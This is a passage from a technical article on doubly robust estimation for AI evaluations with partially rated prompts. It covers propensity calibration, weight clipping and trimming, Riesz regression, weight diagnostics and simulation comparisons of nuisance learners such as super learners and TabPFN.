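Var(μ(X)) contributes 0.04 to the variance, easy prompts add 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.09/0.95² = 0.04, and hard prompts add 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25/0.05² = 10. The total is about 10.1, compared with 0.72 for correct propensities. The estimator is still unbiased, but its standard error rises from 0.027 to √(10.1/1,000) = 0.100, and the 95% interval becomes nearly four times as wide, running from 0.50 to 0.90 instead of 0.65 to 0.75.

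### Why classifiers exaggerate

A propensity model is trained on R, which is always 0 or 1, not on the underlying probabilities. A flexible learner can keep moving its predictions towards those labels after it has fitted the real pattern. If a decision tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only rated or only unrated prompts, its predictions are all exactly 1 or 0. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors, and with enough trees its predictions can also approach 0 or 1.

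Training a model to classify well does little to prevent overconfident probabilities. Ballinari and Bearth (2025), in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, point out that machine-learning methods are generally designed to classify cases correctly rather than to estimate the probability of each class. Raising a prompt's predicted probability of being rated from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves it in the "rated" class, so accuracy doesn't change.

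Not every flexible learner is overconfident. A random forest averages many trees, which tends to pull its predictions away from 0 and 1, although it can still return 0 when every tree predicts 0. In the simulations in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025), boosting tended to be overconfident, while forests were underconfident in some designs and overconfident in others. Logistic regression was usually well calibrated. An analyst therefore can't tell from the type of learner whether its propensity estimates are too extreme or too moderate.

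### Extreme propensities that are correct

A propensity of 0.05 can also be right. Suppose raters really do rate 95% of easy prompts and 5% of hard ones. The evaluator has only 25 rated hard prompts, and a weight of 20 for each is correct. Even with the flat outcome model, the doubly robust estimate is 0.70 on average. With the true outcome model, its standard error is 0.051, which reflects the small number of rated hard prompts. The overconfident model produced a standard error twice as large, even with four times as many rated hard prompts.

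Better estimation can fix overconfident probabilities, because the error is in the model. If overlap is truly lacking, the problem is a shortage of data, and the analyst can only collect more scores, rely on the outcome model or ask about a different population.

*Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (Yang, Thomas and Li, 2026) examines a real lack of overlap between treated and untreated people. Yang, Thomas and Li simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 people, with a treatment effect of exactly 1 for everyone, and fitted logistic propensity models. When both nuisance models were correct and 40% of people were treated, the doubly robust estimator had a root mean squared error of 0.11 under good overlap and 0.47 under poor overlap. When 10% were treated, its error under poor overlap was 2.31, more than twice the treatment effect. The plug-in estimator had smaller errors under poor overlap, 0.14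 with 40% treated and 0.51 with 10% treated.

Under poor overlap, a correct propensity model also gave little protection against a wrong outcome model. When the outcome model used the square of one variable instead of the variable itself, the doubly robust errors were 2.11 and 4.06. The estimator is consistent in this case, but 500 people were too few for consistency to help.

Adding features to X can create extreme propensities. More features make the missing-at-random assumption more plausible, as Ballinari and Bearth note, but they also make it easier to predict which prompts have scores. Some of these features may be unnecessary. Suppose half the hard prompts arrive by day and half at night, raters score 36% of the day prompts and 4% of the night prompts, and time of arrival is unrelated to success. Including time of arrival in X raises the standard error from 0.027 to 0.043 and removes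 no bias.

Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning*, prove a general version of this. A summary of X that keeps everything relevant to the outcome but drops information that predicts only the weight gives a more efficient estimator in large samples. They train a neural network to predict the outcome, freeze the summary it learns, and then learn the weights from that summary. If the network discards a feature that does affect the score, the bias returns.

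### Calibrating the propensities

If the propensity model ranks cases well but exaggerates, the analyst can keep the ranking and correct the values. A calibrator is a function that turns the raw propensity π̂ into a calibrated one. Ballinari and Bearth tested six:

| Method | How it adjusts the raw propensity |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling | logistic regression of R on π̂ |
| Beta scaling | logistic regression of R on log π̂ and log(1 − π̂) |
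| Temperature scaling | divides the log-odds of π̂ by a number T, chosen by maximum likelihood |
| Expectation-consistent calibration | also divides by T, but chooses it so that average confidence equals the share of correct classifications |
| Isotonic regression | fits the best step curve that never decreases |
| Venn-Abers calibration | combines two isotonic regressions, one for each possible value of the new case's R |

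Temperature scaling can correct the propensities in the running example exactly. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.8 are 1.39, so dividing by T = 2.12 turns 0.95 into 0.8 and 0.05 into 0.2. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.70 even with the flat outcome model. In practice, errors in estimated propensities are seldom this even, and a method with one or two adjustable parameters can correct only errors of a particular shape.

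Platt scaling also has a theoretical flaw. Its curve cannot leave raw propensities unchanged, so it slightly distorts a model that was already right. Ballinari and Bearth prove that calibration preserves the estimator's usual large-sample behaviour under certain conditions, which Platt scaling does not meet. Platt scaling still performed well in many of their simulations.

### Ballinari and Bearth's simulations

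The study estimated a treatment effect with a true average of 0.5 from 30 features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. It combined two outcome functions, easy and difficult, with three propensity functions. The easy propensity was a simple logistic curve with almost complete overlap. The difficult one was highly nonlinear and ranged from 10% to 70%, and the extreme one was of the same kind but ranged from 5% to 95%. For each of the six designs, Ballinari and Bearth generated 1,000 samples at each of the sizes 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000.

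They fitted both nuisance models with a random forest, gradient boosting or Lasso, a penalised regression that also used squares and interactions of the features. All versions used AIPW with cross-fitting. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with 2,000 cases, before and after Platt scaling:

| Design | Outcome | Propensity | Forest | Boosting | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | easy | 93.7% → 94.1% | 94.7% → 94.6% | 94.6% → 94.5% |
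| 2 | easy | difficult | 84.2% → 93.8% | 87.7% → 93.4% | 84.8% → 94.2% |
| 3 | difficult | easy | 93.0% → 94.8% | 94.4% → 94.8% | 95.0% → 94.9% |
| 4 | difficult | difficult | 80.8% → 94.1% | 76.0% → 93.8% | 28.2% → 69.7% |
| 5 | easy | extreme | 46.5% → 91.6% | 28.4% → 88.9% | 47.0% → 92.2% |
| 6 | difficult | extreme | 37.0% → 94.8% | 7.5% → 92.7% | 29.4% → 83.8% |

Calibration made a large difference except where the propensity was easy to estimate, where it made almost none. In design 5, Platt scaling cut the forest's bias from 0.109 to 0.035, while the spread of the estimates rose from 0.054 to 0.063.

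That increase in spread suggests that these forests were underconfident. Correcting overconfident propensities would shrink the largest weights and make the estimates less variable, but here the calibrated weights seem to have been larger than the raw ones. Normalising the weights and cutting off the largest also did little, raising the forest's coverage in design 5 from 46.5% to 51.5%. The simulations are good evidence that wrong propensities greatly reduce coverage and that calibration can restore much of it, but they are weaker evidence about overconfidence in particular.

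A larger sample did not fix the low coverage. With 8,000 cases in design 5, the forest's coverage was 18.3% without calibration and 83.3% with Platt scaling. Even after calibration, the remaining bias shrank more slowly than the intervals did.

The results for Lasso were less reliable. Platt scaling raised Lasso's coverage in design 6 from 29.4% to 83.8%, partly by making the intervals much wider, but it also raised the root mean squared error from 0.159 to 0.285. Ballinari and Bearth write that every method except isotonic regression at least halved the error in this design, but their results show this only for the forest. Venn-Abers calibration was the most dependable, with a Lasso error of 0.075 and coverage of 93.8%.

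They also applied the methods to records of 80,706 unemployed people in Switzerland, 2,412 of whom took a language course. With a forest and the full data, the estimated effect of the course on employment over the following six months was about −0.59 months, with or without calibration. In one random eighth of the data, the estimate was −0.73 without calibration and −0.61 with Platt scaling. Calibration helped less on average. Over ten such draws, the uncalibrated estimates averaged −0.70 and the Platt-scaled estimates −0.66.

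### Zeros and ones from isotonic regression

Plain isotonic regression greatly increased the error in the same simulations. With the forest in design 5, the root mean squared error was 1.607, compared with 0.122 without calibration. Even in design 1, where nothing needed correcting, it rose from 0.050 to 1.216. Coverage in design 5 was 90.3%, but only because the intervals were extremely wide.

Isotonic regression can give a case a propensity of exactly 0. Suppose eight prompts, in order of raw propensity, have R values of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Isotonic regression averages neighbouring values until the sequence never falls, which gives the first two prompts a propensity of 0, the next three 1/3 and the last three 1. If a ninth prompt has a lower raw propensity than these eight, its calibrated propensity is also 0, and if a rater did score it, its weight is 1/0. Ballinari and Bearth fitted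 the curve on some cases and used it on others, so this could happen whenever the lowest case in the calibration set was untreated. In a treatment comparison, an untreated case with a propensity of 1 also gets a weight of 1/0.

Venn-Abers calibration avoids the zero by adding the ninth prompt to the other eight before fitting the curve. With R = 0 for the new prompt, its fitted propensity is p₀ = 0. With R = 1, the first three prompts average 1/3, and so p₁ = 1/3. The method combines them as

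p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) = (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.25,

which gives the prompt a weight of 4.

The other solution is to fit a single curve to all the cases that enter the final estimate, as van der Laan and colleagues do when they calibrate both nuisance models. The zeros are then usually harmless, as van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*. A block with a calibrated propensity of 0, like the first two prompts above, contains no scored cases, so its infinite weight never multiplies an actual error. For extra protection, they either cap all weights at the largest finite one, which leaves the weights of scored cases unchanged, or require every block to contain at least one scored case.

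Nobody rated the first two prompts, and no rated prompt represents them in the correction, so even with the guard, the estimate for them depends entirely on the outcome model.

Klaassen and colleagues compared these ways of dividing the data. The nested scheme withholds part of each training set for the calibrator. The full-sample scheme is the one just described. The table shows the root mean squared error of AIPW with boosted propensities, which were overconfident:

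| Design | No calibration | Propensities kept within 1% and 99% | Nested isotonic | Full-sample isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20 features, noisy | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2: poor overlap | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3: nonlinear | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4: 10% treated | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The nested version also worked only with the 1% limit, while the full-sample version was stable without it. Fitting a separate curve to each held-out fold and applying it to that same fold did about as well as the full-sample version. Klaassen and colleagues attribute Ballinari and Bearth's poor isotonic results to small calibration sets. That is consistent with the zero-weight explanation, because a curve fitted to few cases is more likely to begin with a run of untreated cases and to be applied to a new case outside its range.

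Uncalibrated forests gave the most extreme result, an AIPW error of about 2.9 billion in design 2. Only a propensity of practically 0 or 1 could produce an error that large. The 1% limit alone reduced it to 0.39.

### Limiting, trimming and normalising the weights

Simpler remedies keep the propensity model and change how the estimator uses it. Truncation, or clipping, raises any propensity below a chosen limit to that limit. In the overconfident example, a limit of 0.1 halves the weight of each rated hard prompt and moves the estimate from 0.24 to 0.54. A limit of 0.2 would remove nearly all of the error, but the evaluator would have to know the right answer to choose it.

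When the extreme propensities are correct, clipping them introduces bias unless the outcome model is also correct. If raters do rate 5% of hard prompts, clipping at 0.1 changes the estimate with the flat outcome model from 0.70 to 0.775. With the true outcome model, the estimate stays at 0.70 and the standard error falls from 0.051 to 0.027. Clipping makes the estimate more precise by relying more on the outcome model where scores are scarce. Estimators for logged decisions often shrink large weights smoothly for the same reason.

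Clipping cannot make estimates reliable when the treated and untreated groups barely overlap. In Karim's job-training example, clipping changed 2,093 of the 2,675 estimated propensities in one run. All six doubly robust methods estimated that training reduced earnings. With double cross-fitting, the estimated loss was $881 for AIPW and $5,644 for TMLE.

Trimming removes cases with extreme propensities. A common rule of thumb for estimating treatment effects is to discard everyone with a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, trimming at 0.05 reduced the doubly robust error under poor overlap from 0.47 to 0.16 with 40% treated, and from 2.31 to 0.25 with 10% treated. It also removed most of the added error from a wrong outcome model. With both models wrong, it reduced the error only from 1.07 to 0.86 with 40% treated, because most of that error was bias.

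Trimming usually changes the quantity being estimated. These gains came without that change because the treatment effect was the same for everyone. In the running example, discarding prompts with an estimated propensity below 0.1 would remove every hard prompt, so the evaluator would get a fairly accurate answer for easy prompts and none for the rest. When overlap is poor, Yang and colleagues recommend shifting to a population with adequate overlap, either by trimming or by overlap weighting, which gives most weight to people who could plausibly have received either treatment. That is reasonable if somebody cares about the new population, but it does not help a developer who wants to know how a system handles hard prompts.

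Normalisation divides the weighted errors by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the overconfident example, the weights sum to 400/0.95 + 100/0.05 = 2,421. The weighting estimate is an impossible 1.38 without normalisation and 0.57 with it. The doubly robust estimate with the flat outcome model also becomes 0.57. Normalisation keeps the whole population and usually reduces variance, but it introduces a small bias in small samples. It corrects the overall scale of the weights but not their proportions, so hard prompts still have 19 times the weight of easy ones instead of four times.

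| Remedy, with propensities of 0.95 and 0.05 and a flat outcome model | Estimate | Population described |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | all prompts |
| Limit of 0.1 on propensities | 0.54 | all prompts |
| Normalised weights | 0.57 | all prompts |
| Trimming below 0.1 | 0.88 | easy prompts only |
| Calibration | 0.70 | all prompts |

### Learning the weights directly

Riesz regression fits the weight directly, whereas all the remedies so far invert an estimated propensity. Its name comes from a theorem of Frigyes Riesz, which implies that many targets, including θ, equal a weighted average of expected scores. For an average with missing scores, the weight is R/π(X), known as the Riesz representer.

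Let w(X) be a candidate for the weight of a scored case. Ideally the analyst would choose w to minimise its squared distance from 1/π(X) among scored cases, E[R(w − 1/π)²]. Expanding the square gives

E[Rw²] − 2E[Rw/π] + E[R/π²].

Among cases with the same X, R averages π. The middle term therefore becomes −2E[w], and the last does not depend on w. What remains contains no unknown propensity, and the analyst can minimise its sample version:

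L(w) = (1/n) Σ [ Rᵢ w(Xᵢ)² − 2w(Xᵢ) ].

This is the Riesz loss. For the hard prompts in the running example, the sum is 100w² − 1,000w, which is smallest at w = 5. For the easy prompts it is 400w² − 1,000w, which is smallest at w = 1.25. These are the correct weights. The squared term penalizes large weights on scored cases, and the linear term raises the weights where there are many cases to represent.

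Waagepetersen and colleagues list versions of this method for Lasso, random forests, neural networks, kernel methods and boosting. These versions often require changes to ordinary software. Lee and Schuler (2025) explain in *RieszBoost* that standard boosting programs evaluate a model only at the observed data, but the Riesz loss for a treatment effect also needs each person's weight under the treatment they did not receive. They solve this by adding artificial rows for the missing combinations. In their simulations, the method performed as well as or better than inverting an estimated propensity.

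*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) argues that, when outcomes are observed selectively, learning the weight directly can reduce instability from small selection probabilities. This can introduce bias, because a learner that smooths its predictions tends to underestimate the largest weights, which makes the correction too small where the outcome model is also wrong. Van der Laan, Lin and colleagues warn that neural networks and boosted trees can produce poorly calibrated weights even when trained with the Riesz loss. They correct the weights with an isotonic step that minimises the same loss over step functions.

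### Checking the weights

An analyst can compute several warning signs before looking at the estimate. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², summed over scored cases. It equals the number of scored cases when all weights are the same and falls as a few weights dominate. The Brier score is the average of (π̂ − R)², so lower is better. The table compares four propensity models for the same 1,000 prompts, and its last column uses the flat outcome model:

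| Propensities (easy, hard) | Largest weight | Sum of weights | Effective sample size | Brier score | Riesz loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 (correct) | 5 | 1,000 | 320 | 0.160 | −3.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 2.9 | 901 | 461 | 0.183 | −2.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.250 | −2.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 20 | 2,421 | 145 | 0.183 | 19.4 | 0.24 |

The largest weight and the effective sample size show how much the estimate depends on a few cases, but not whether the weights are right. The model that ignores difficulty does best on both measures. If raters really scored only 5% of hard prompts, the correct weights would give an effective sample size of 95, lower than the overconfident model's 145.

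The sum of the weights should be close to the number of cases. Here, this check identifies the overconfident model but not the flat one, whose weights sum to exactly 1,000.

Ballinari and Bearth recommend choosing the calibration method with the lowest Brier score, because lower Brier scores were associated with lower bias in their simulations. But the Brier score measures errors in the propensity, not in its inverse. Two models with estimates of 0.78 and 0.24 have the same Brier score of 0.183, and the overconfident model has a better Brier score than the flat one, which is much closer to the truth. When few cases have a score, important differences between models also barely change the Brier score. In the full Swiss data, Platt scaling lowered the forest's Brier score only from 0.0287 to 0.0280 but raised the standard error from 0.021 to 0.030.

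The Riesz loss, computed on held-out cases, ranks the four models in the order of their errors. Its best attainable value, −E[1/π(X)], is unknown, so the loss can compare models but cannot show that any of them is good enough.

A calibration plot groups cases by estimated propensity and shows the share in each group that has a score. For the overconfident model, the group at 0.05 would show a share of 0.20, an obvious fault. Klaassen and colleagues advise checking the two ends of the plot most closely, since errors in the middle hardly affect the weights. A summary that averages over the whole plot can hide errors at the ends. For example, the usual squared calibration error is 0.0225 for both the overconfident model and the model that estimates 0.65 and 0.35. Van der Laan, Lin and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the estimated propensity instead, as the average of (observed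 share/π̂ − 1)². This is 4.5 for the overconfident model and 0.12 for the other.

Calibration plots also have a more basic limitation, because they show only one part of a propensity model's error. Klaassen and colleagues split the squared error into calibration error and lost precision, which is the variation in true propensities among cases with the same estimated propensity. The plot shows only calibration error. Half of all prompts have a rating, so the model that assigns 0.5 to everything has a perfect plot, yet the resulting estimate is 0.82. An isotonic curve fitted to the full sample also produces a perfect plot on that sample, however poorly the original model ranked the cases.

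A balance check can find problems that the plot misses. For each kind of case, the weights of the scored cases should add up to the total number of cases of that kind. *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026) adds a second check, whether X can predict the outcome model's remaining errors, and shows how to estimate both from the evaluation data. In the overconfident example, the weights of easy prompts add up to 421 instead of 500, a proportional shortfall of 0.16, and the flat outcome model is 0.1 too low. The weights of hard prompts add up to 2,000 instead of 500, a proportional shortfall of −3, and the outcome model is 0.3 too high. Multiplying each shortfall by the outcome model's error (prediction minus truth) gives −0.016 for easy prompts and −0.9 for hard ones. Their average, −0.46, is the entire bias, and subtracting it from the estimate of 0.24 recovers 0.70.

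The calculation is easy with two kinds of prompt, but with many features hardly any two cases are alike, so the method has to average over pairs of similar cases. It can then miss an imbalance that varies over differences smaller than those between neighbouring cases. Like every other check here, it also cannot detect raters who respond to whether the answer itself succeeded.

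## Random forests, super learners and linear models compared

Most studies that compare nuisance learners estimate treatment effects, but they use the same estimators, AIPW and TMLE. As in the Melbourne study, the analyst computes doubly robust estimates of the average outcome with and without treatment, then subtracts the second from the first.

The results apply only partly to model evaluation. In a treatment comparison, propensities near 1 cause as much trouble as those near 0, because untreated people get a weight of 1/(1 − π̂). The simulated outcomes are mostly continuous, whereas many evaluation scores are pass or fail. At least a quarter of the simulated people receive the treatment, but an evaluator may have ratings for a much smaller share of cases. The learners also receive every relevant variable as a column of numbers, while an evaluator has to extract features from the text of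 a prompt. Most of the failures below cannot happen if the evaluator draws the rated cases at random with known propensities and cross-fits the outcome model.

### Earlier simulations

Naimi, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Challenges in Obtaining Valid Causal Effect Estimates With Machine Learning Algorithms*, simulated four independent, normally distributed variables, C₁ to C₄, and a treatment that adds 6 to everyone's outcome:

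log-odds of treatment = −1 + 0.56(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄)

outcome = 120 + 6 × treatment + 3(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄) + noise.

In the simple design, the learners saw C₁ to C₄, so linear and logistic regression had the correct form. In the complex design, they saw only four distorted versions, taken from Kang and Schafer:

Z₁ = exp(C₁/2)

Z₂ = C₂/(1 + exp(C₁)) + 10

Z₃ = (C₁C₃/25 + 0.6)³

Z₄ = (C₂ + C₄ + 20)².

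A super learner made of random forests and boosted trees had poor coverage without sample splitting. Even in the simple design, its AIPW intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of samples and its TMLE intervals in 22% to 29%, compared with 92% to 95% for the correct regressions. Sample splitting raised coverage in the simple design, to nearly 95% in the best cases. In the complex design, coverage reached 95% only when Naimi and colleagues also included interactions between every pair of features and added generalized additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each feature and sum the curves.

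C₁ can be calculated from Z₁, and C₂ + C₄ from the square root of Z₄, but interactions matter for C₃ because it appears only in Z₃, multiplied by C₁. The same value of Z₃ can arise when C₁ and C₃ are both positive or both negative, so Z₃ alone doesn't show whether C₃ is high or low. A model that adds up a separate effect for each feature therefore misses C₃ entirely, whereas one that combines Z₁ with Z₃ can recover it. Among people alike in the other variables, C₃ is about 0.52 higher for the treated, and each unit of C₃ adds 3 to the outcome, so missing it would bias the estimate by about 1.6, a quarter of the true effect.

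Zivich and Breskin (2020), in *Machine learning for causal inference*, also favoured flexible ensembles. They simulated 2,000 samples of 3,000 people to estimate how statins affect heart disease, with thresholds, logarithms and squared terms in the true relationships. Their super learner combined the plain mean, a logistic regression, two generalized additive models, a random forest and a small neural network. These are the results for AIPW with double cross-fitting:

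| Nuisance models | Bias | Standard-error ratio | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions of the correct form | 0.000 | 1.05 | 0.084 | 95.2% |
| Regressions without curves or interactions | −0.015 | 1.14 | 0.096 | 90.9% |
| Super learner | −0.001 | 1.00 | 0.080 | 95.6% |

Without cross-fitting, the super learner's standard errors were about 10% too small and its coverage was 91.3%. Cross-fitting raised the wrong regressions' coverage from 84.4% to 90.9% by widening the intervals, since the bias hardly changed.

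In *REFINE2*, Meng and Huang (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 331 real variables measured on 1,178 people in a cohort study and simulated only the treatments and outcomes. In nearly every scenario, smooth learners (ordinary regression, Lasso and splines) did better than libraries with forests and boosting.

Differences between the data designs can explain the disagreement. Naimi and colleagues and Zivich and Breskin used four features, thousands of people in most samples, and relationships that a straight line fits badly, so flexible learners had nonlinear patterns to learn and enough data to learn them. Meng and Huang had one feature for every 3.6 people. Their double cross-fitting divided the sample into three parts, so each model was trained on about 393 people with 331 features. Lasso can discard most of the features, but a forest trained on so few people may fit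 noise. Meng and Huang also generated treatments and outcomes from models they specified themselves, which may have suited the smooth learners.

### A comparison on the same data

*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, November 2026) returned to the simple and complex designs with a wider range of learners, generating 200 datasets at each of three sample sizes (200, 1,200 and 5,000). The conventional learners included linear and logistic regression, a random forest, and the highly adaptive lasso, which builds a flexible function from many small steps or bends and penalises their total size.

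They also tested three super learners. The flexible one used the library that had worked best for Naimi and colleagues: two forests, two boosted-tree models and six generalized additive models, all with pairwise interactions. The lightweight one, which had done well in another study of the same design, combined ordinary regression, stepwise regression with interactions, adaptive splines and the plain mean. The default one came with standard software and combined ordinary regression, Lasso, a generalized additive model and a Bayesian version of boosted trees. Two newer models, TabPFN and Mitra, are neural networks trained in advance on artificial tables.

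The table gives results for TMLE with 1,200 people and cross-fitting. Bias is shown as a percentage of the true effect. The last row uses the true nuisance functions, which need no cross-fitting.

| Learner | Simple: bias | SE ratio | Width | Coverage | Complex: bias | SE ratio | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic models | 0.9% | 1.03 | 1.88 | 96% | 30.2% | 1.03 | 1.95 | 5% |
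| Random forest | 8.6% | 1.05 | 2.04 | 84% | 18.9% | 1.08 | 2.17 | 47% |
| Highly adaptive lasso | 3.0% | 0.86 | 1.78 | 90% | 17.3% | 0.93 | 1.90 | 43% |
| Flexible super learner | 1.2% | 0.98 | 2.01 | 95% | 12.2% | 0.97 | 2.02 | 69% |
| Lightweight super learner | 0.8% | 1.01 | 1.84 | 95% | 17.9% | 0.92 | 1.95 | 42% |
| Default super learner | 0.9% | 1.04 | 1.90 | 96% | 21.6% | 1.03 | 1.96 | 27% |
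| TabPFN | 0.9% | 1.14 | 2.15 | 98% | 6.0% | 1.12 | 2.20 | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 1.02 | 1.89 | 96% | 3.2% | 1.04 | 1.95 | 94% |
| True functions | 0.9% | 0.98 | 1.82 | 94% | 0.9% | 0.98 | 1.82 | 94% |

In the complex design, bias causes nearly all of the poor coverage. Linear models and Mitra had intervals of the same average width, 1.95, and similar standard-error ratios, but the linear models' intervals covered the true effect 5% of the time and Mitra's 94%. An analyst could not tell from the two intervals alone which to prefer. The linear models' bias of 30% is close to the 26% expected from missing C₃ altogether. The flexible super learner seems to have recovered about half of the missing information.

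TabPFN's 93% coverage is partly due to standard errors that were 12% too large. With correct standard errors and the same bias, the formula in Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas's study gives coverage of about 89%. Mitra had half TabPFN's bias and narrower intervals.

The random forest was the only learner with a large bias in the simple design. A forest averages the outcomes of similar people, so it approximates a sloping line with small steps. It also flattens the line at the ends, where there is nobody further out to include in the average. Linear regression has neither problem when the true relationship is linear.

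### How TabPFN works

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, a type of neural network for tabular data. Its developers trained it once, on millions of artificial datasets, each generated from a randomly drawn system of causes and effects. They hid some of the values in each dataset and trained the network to predict them from the remaining rows. A user supplies labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and the network returns predictions without updating its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do something similar when a prompt contains worked examples.

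In the running example, an evaluator would use TabPFN twice. For the outcome model, the labelled rows are the 500 rated prompts with their scores, and TabPFN predicts scores for all 1,000 prompts. For the propensity model, all 1,000 prompts are labelled rows, and the label is R. With cross-fitting, the labelled rows used to predict each fold come only from the other folds.

Weckstein and colleagues suggest that training TabPFN on so many kinds of data has a similar effect to combining many algorithms in a super learner. The analyst doesn't have to choose a library of algorithms or tune anything. With cross-fitting, the two nuisance models took about 8 seconds on a graphics processor or 30 on a laptop, compared with 210 seconds for the flexible super learner. But TabPFN may predict poorly when the real relationships are unlike those in its artificial training datasets, and an analyst can't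 easily tell whether they are.

### Why larger samples made coverage worse

In the complex design, coverage for every learner except TabPFN and Mitra tended to fall as the sample grew. With 5,000 people, the bias was still 8% to 10% for the three super learners and about 30% for linear models, but below 2% for TabPFN.

For the flexible super learner, the bias shrank more slowly than the standard error, as in the earlier table of falling coverage. With 1,200 people, its bias was 0.73 (12.2% of 6) and its average standard error was 0.52, so the bias was 1.4 standard errors. With 5,000 people, a bias of 8% to 10% is 0.48 to 0.60, and the standard error should roughly halve to about 0.25, which makes the bias 1.9 to 2.4 standard errors. Coverage would then be between about a third and a half, even though the estimate is more accurate.

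The highly adaptive lasso's bias also rose in absolute terms, from 17% with 1,200 people to nearly 30% with 5,000. This may be because the team saved computing time in the largest samples by fixing a setting that it otherwise chose from the data, a simplification that can remove the method's strong theoretical guarantees.

### Cross-fitting and memorised labels

Cross-fitting helped the most flexible conventional learners most. The table shows the change at 1,200 people, from no cross-fitting to cross-fitting:

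| Learner | Simple: SE ratio | Coverage | Complex: SE ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic models | 1.00 → 1.03 | 96% → 96% | 1.01 → 1.03 | 5% → 5% |
| Random forest | 0.62 → 1.05 | 44% → 84% | 0.62 → 1.08 | 14% → 47% |
| Flexible super learner | 0.72 → 0.98 | 85% → 95% | 0.63 → 0.97 | 44% → 69% |
| TabPFN | 0.95 → 1.14 | 94% → 98% | 0.82 → 1.12 | 86% → 93% |
| Mitra | 0.94 → 1.02 | 95% → 96% | 0.86 → 1.04 | 91% → 94% |

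The gains from cross-fitting came from wider intervals. Cross-fitting barely changed the forest's bias in the complex design, which was 19.0% without it and 18.9% with it. TabPFN needed cross-fitting less at this sample size, and in the simple design cross-fitting made its intervals wider than necessary.

Without cross-fitting, TabPFN had the worst standard errors of any learner with 200 people, at less than half the correct size. Cross-fitting raised its coverage by 27.5 percentage points in the simple design and 41.5 in the complex one. The propensity model was probably the cause of the poor standard errors. Weckstein and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well this model separated treated from untreated people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen treated person has a higher estimated propensity than a randomly chosen untreated one. It was 0.95 to 0.97 on people whose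 labels TabPFN had in its input and 0.70 to 0.72 on people from held-out folds. TabPFN's weights never change, but it can in effect copy a person's label when that person is also among the labelled rows in its input.

When the propensity model memorises its training labels, the reported standard error is too small. Suppose that, in the running example, the outcome model predicts the observed success rate at each difficulty and the propensity model has memorised R, so every rated prompt has an estimated propensity close to 1. A rated hard prompt then gets a weight of about 1 instead of 5. The reported standard error is √(0.101/1,000) = 0.010, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.027, so the interval contains the true value about half the time.

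### Results with real background data

Weckstein and colleagues also used 58 real variables on 4,802 mothers and children from a study of pregnancy. They simulated treatments and outcomes in 44 settings, varying the shape of the relationships, the share treated and the amount of overlap, and drew 50 samples of 1,000 pairs for each setting. They estimated the average effect on the treated in all 44 settings and the average effect on everyone in the 35 with full overlap.

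With TMLE and cross-fitting, TabPFN had the smallest root mean squared error in all 35 settings for the first target and in 38 of 44 for the second. Its average bias was 0.8% for the first and 0.9% for the second, about half that of the next best learner. The lightweight and default super learners came next, ahead of the flexible one, the reverse of their order in the complex design. Because there were so many more features, the team had limited the flexible library to the 20 most relevant ones and excluded pairwise interactions.

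Coverage was not significantly below 95% in at least 94% of settings for TabPFN, 91% for the default super learner and 89% for linear models. For the other learners, that share ranged from 3% to 70%. But with only 50 samples per setting, even an observed coverage of 90% is not significantly below 95%. The linear models' intervals were more than four times as wide as TabPFN's, so they were much less informative even when they contained the true value.

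Without cross-fitting, TabPFN memorised the treatment labels almost perfectly, with an AUC close to 1 even though treatment was hard to predict. It estimated the true propensities less accurately than any other learner. For the average effect in the whole population, coverage was 58% with TMLE and 85% with AIPW. Weckstein and colleagues think extreme weights disturbed TMLE's targeting step.

The arithmetic of the targeting step supports this. The study kept propensities between 0.025 and 0.975. For the average outcome under treatment, TMLE estimates ε from treated people, whose memorised inverse propensity is about 1, and then shifts everyone's prediction by ε/π̂. For untreated people, whose memorised propensity is at the lower limit of 0.025, the shift is 40ε, so an error of 0.02 in ε moves their predictions by 0.8 on the log-odds scale. AIPW avoids this problem because it uses 1/π̂ only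 for treated people. Cross-fitting removed the difference between the two estimators.

### Why the flexible super learner did worse than before

In the complex design, the flexible library reached 95% coverage for Naimi and colleagues but only 69% for Weckstein and colleagues with 1,200 people. Weckstein and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results exactly, and they suspect that the earlier simulation multiplied C₂ and C₄ in the formula for Z₄, where the published formula adds them.

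Results for ordinary regression also suggest that the data differed. Both teams applied TMLE with linear and logistic models to 1,200 people without cross-fitting, so there was little tuning that could differ. Coverage was 0% in the earlier study and 5% in the later one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The way the earlier study split its sample is a less plausible explanation. Naimi and colleagues describe fitting the models on one fold and predicting for the others, which would have left their learners less data to train on.

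Nobody has settled the question, but 69% is the safer figure because it comes from the design printed in both articles. The earlier study's broader advice still holds. In the complex design, the flexible super learner had the highest coverage of the conventional learners, and it needed cross-fitting to achieve this.

### Analytic and bootstrap intervals by learner

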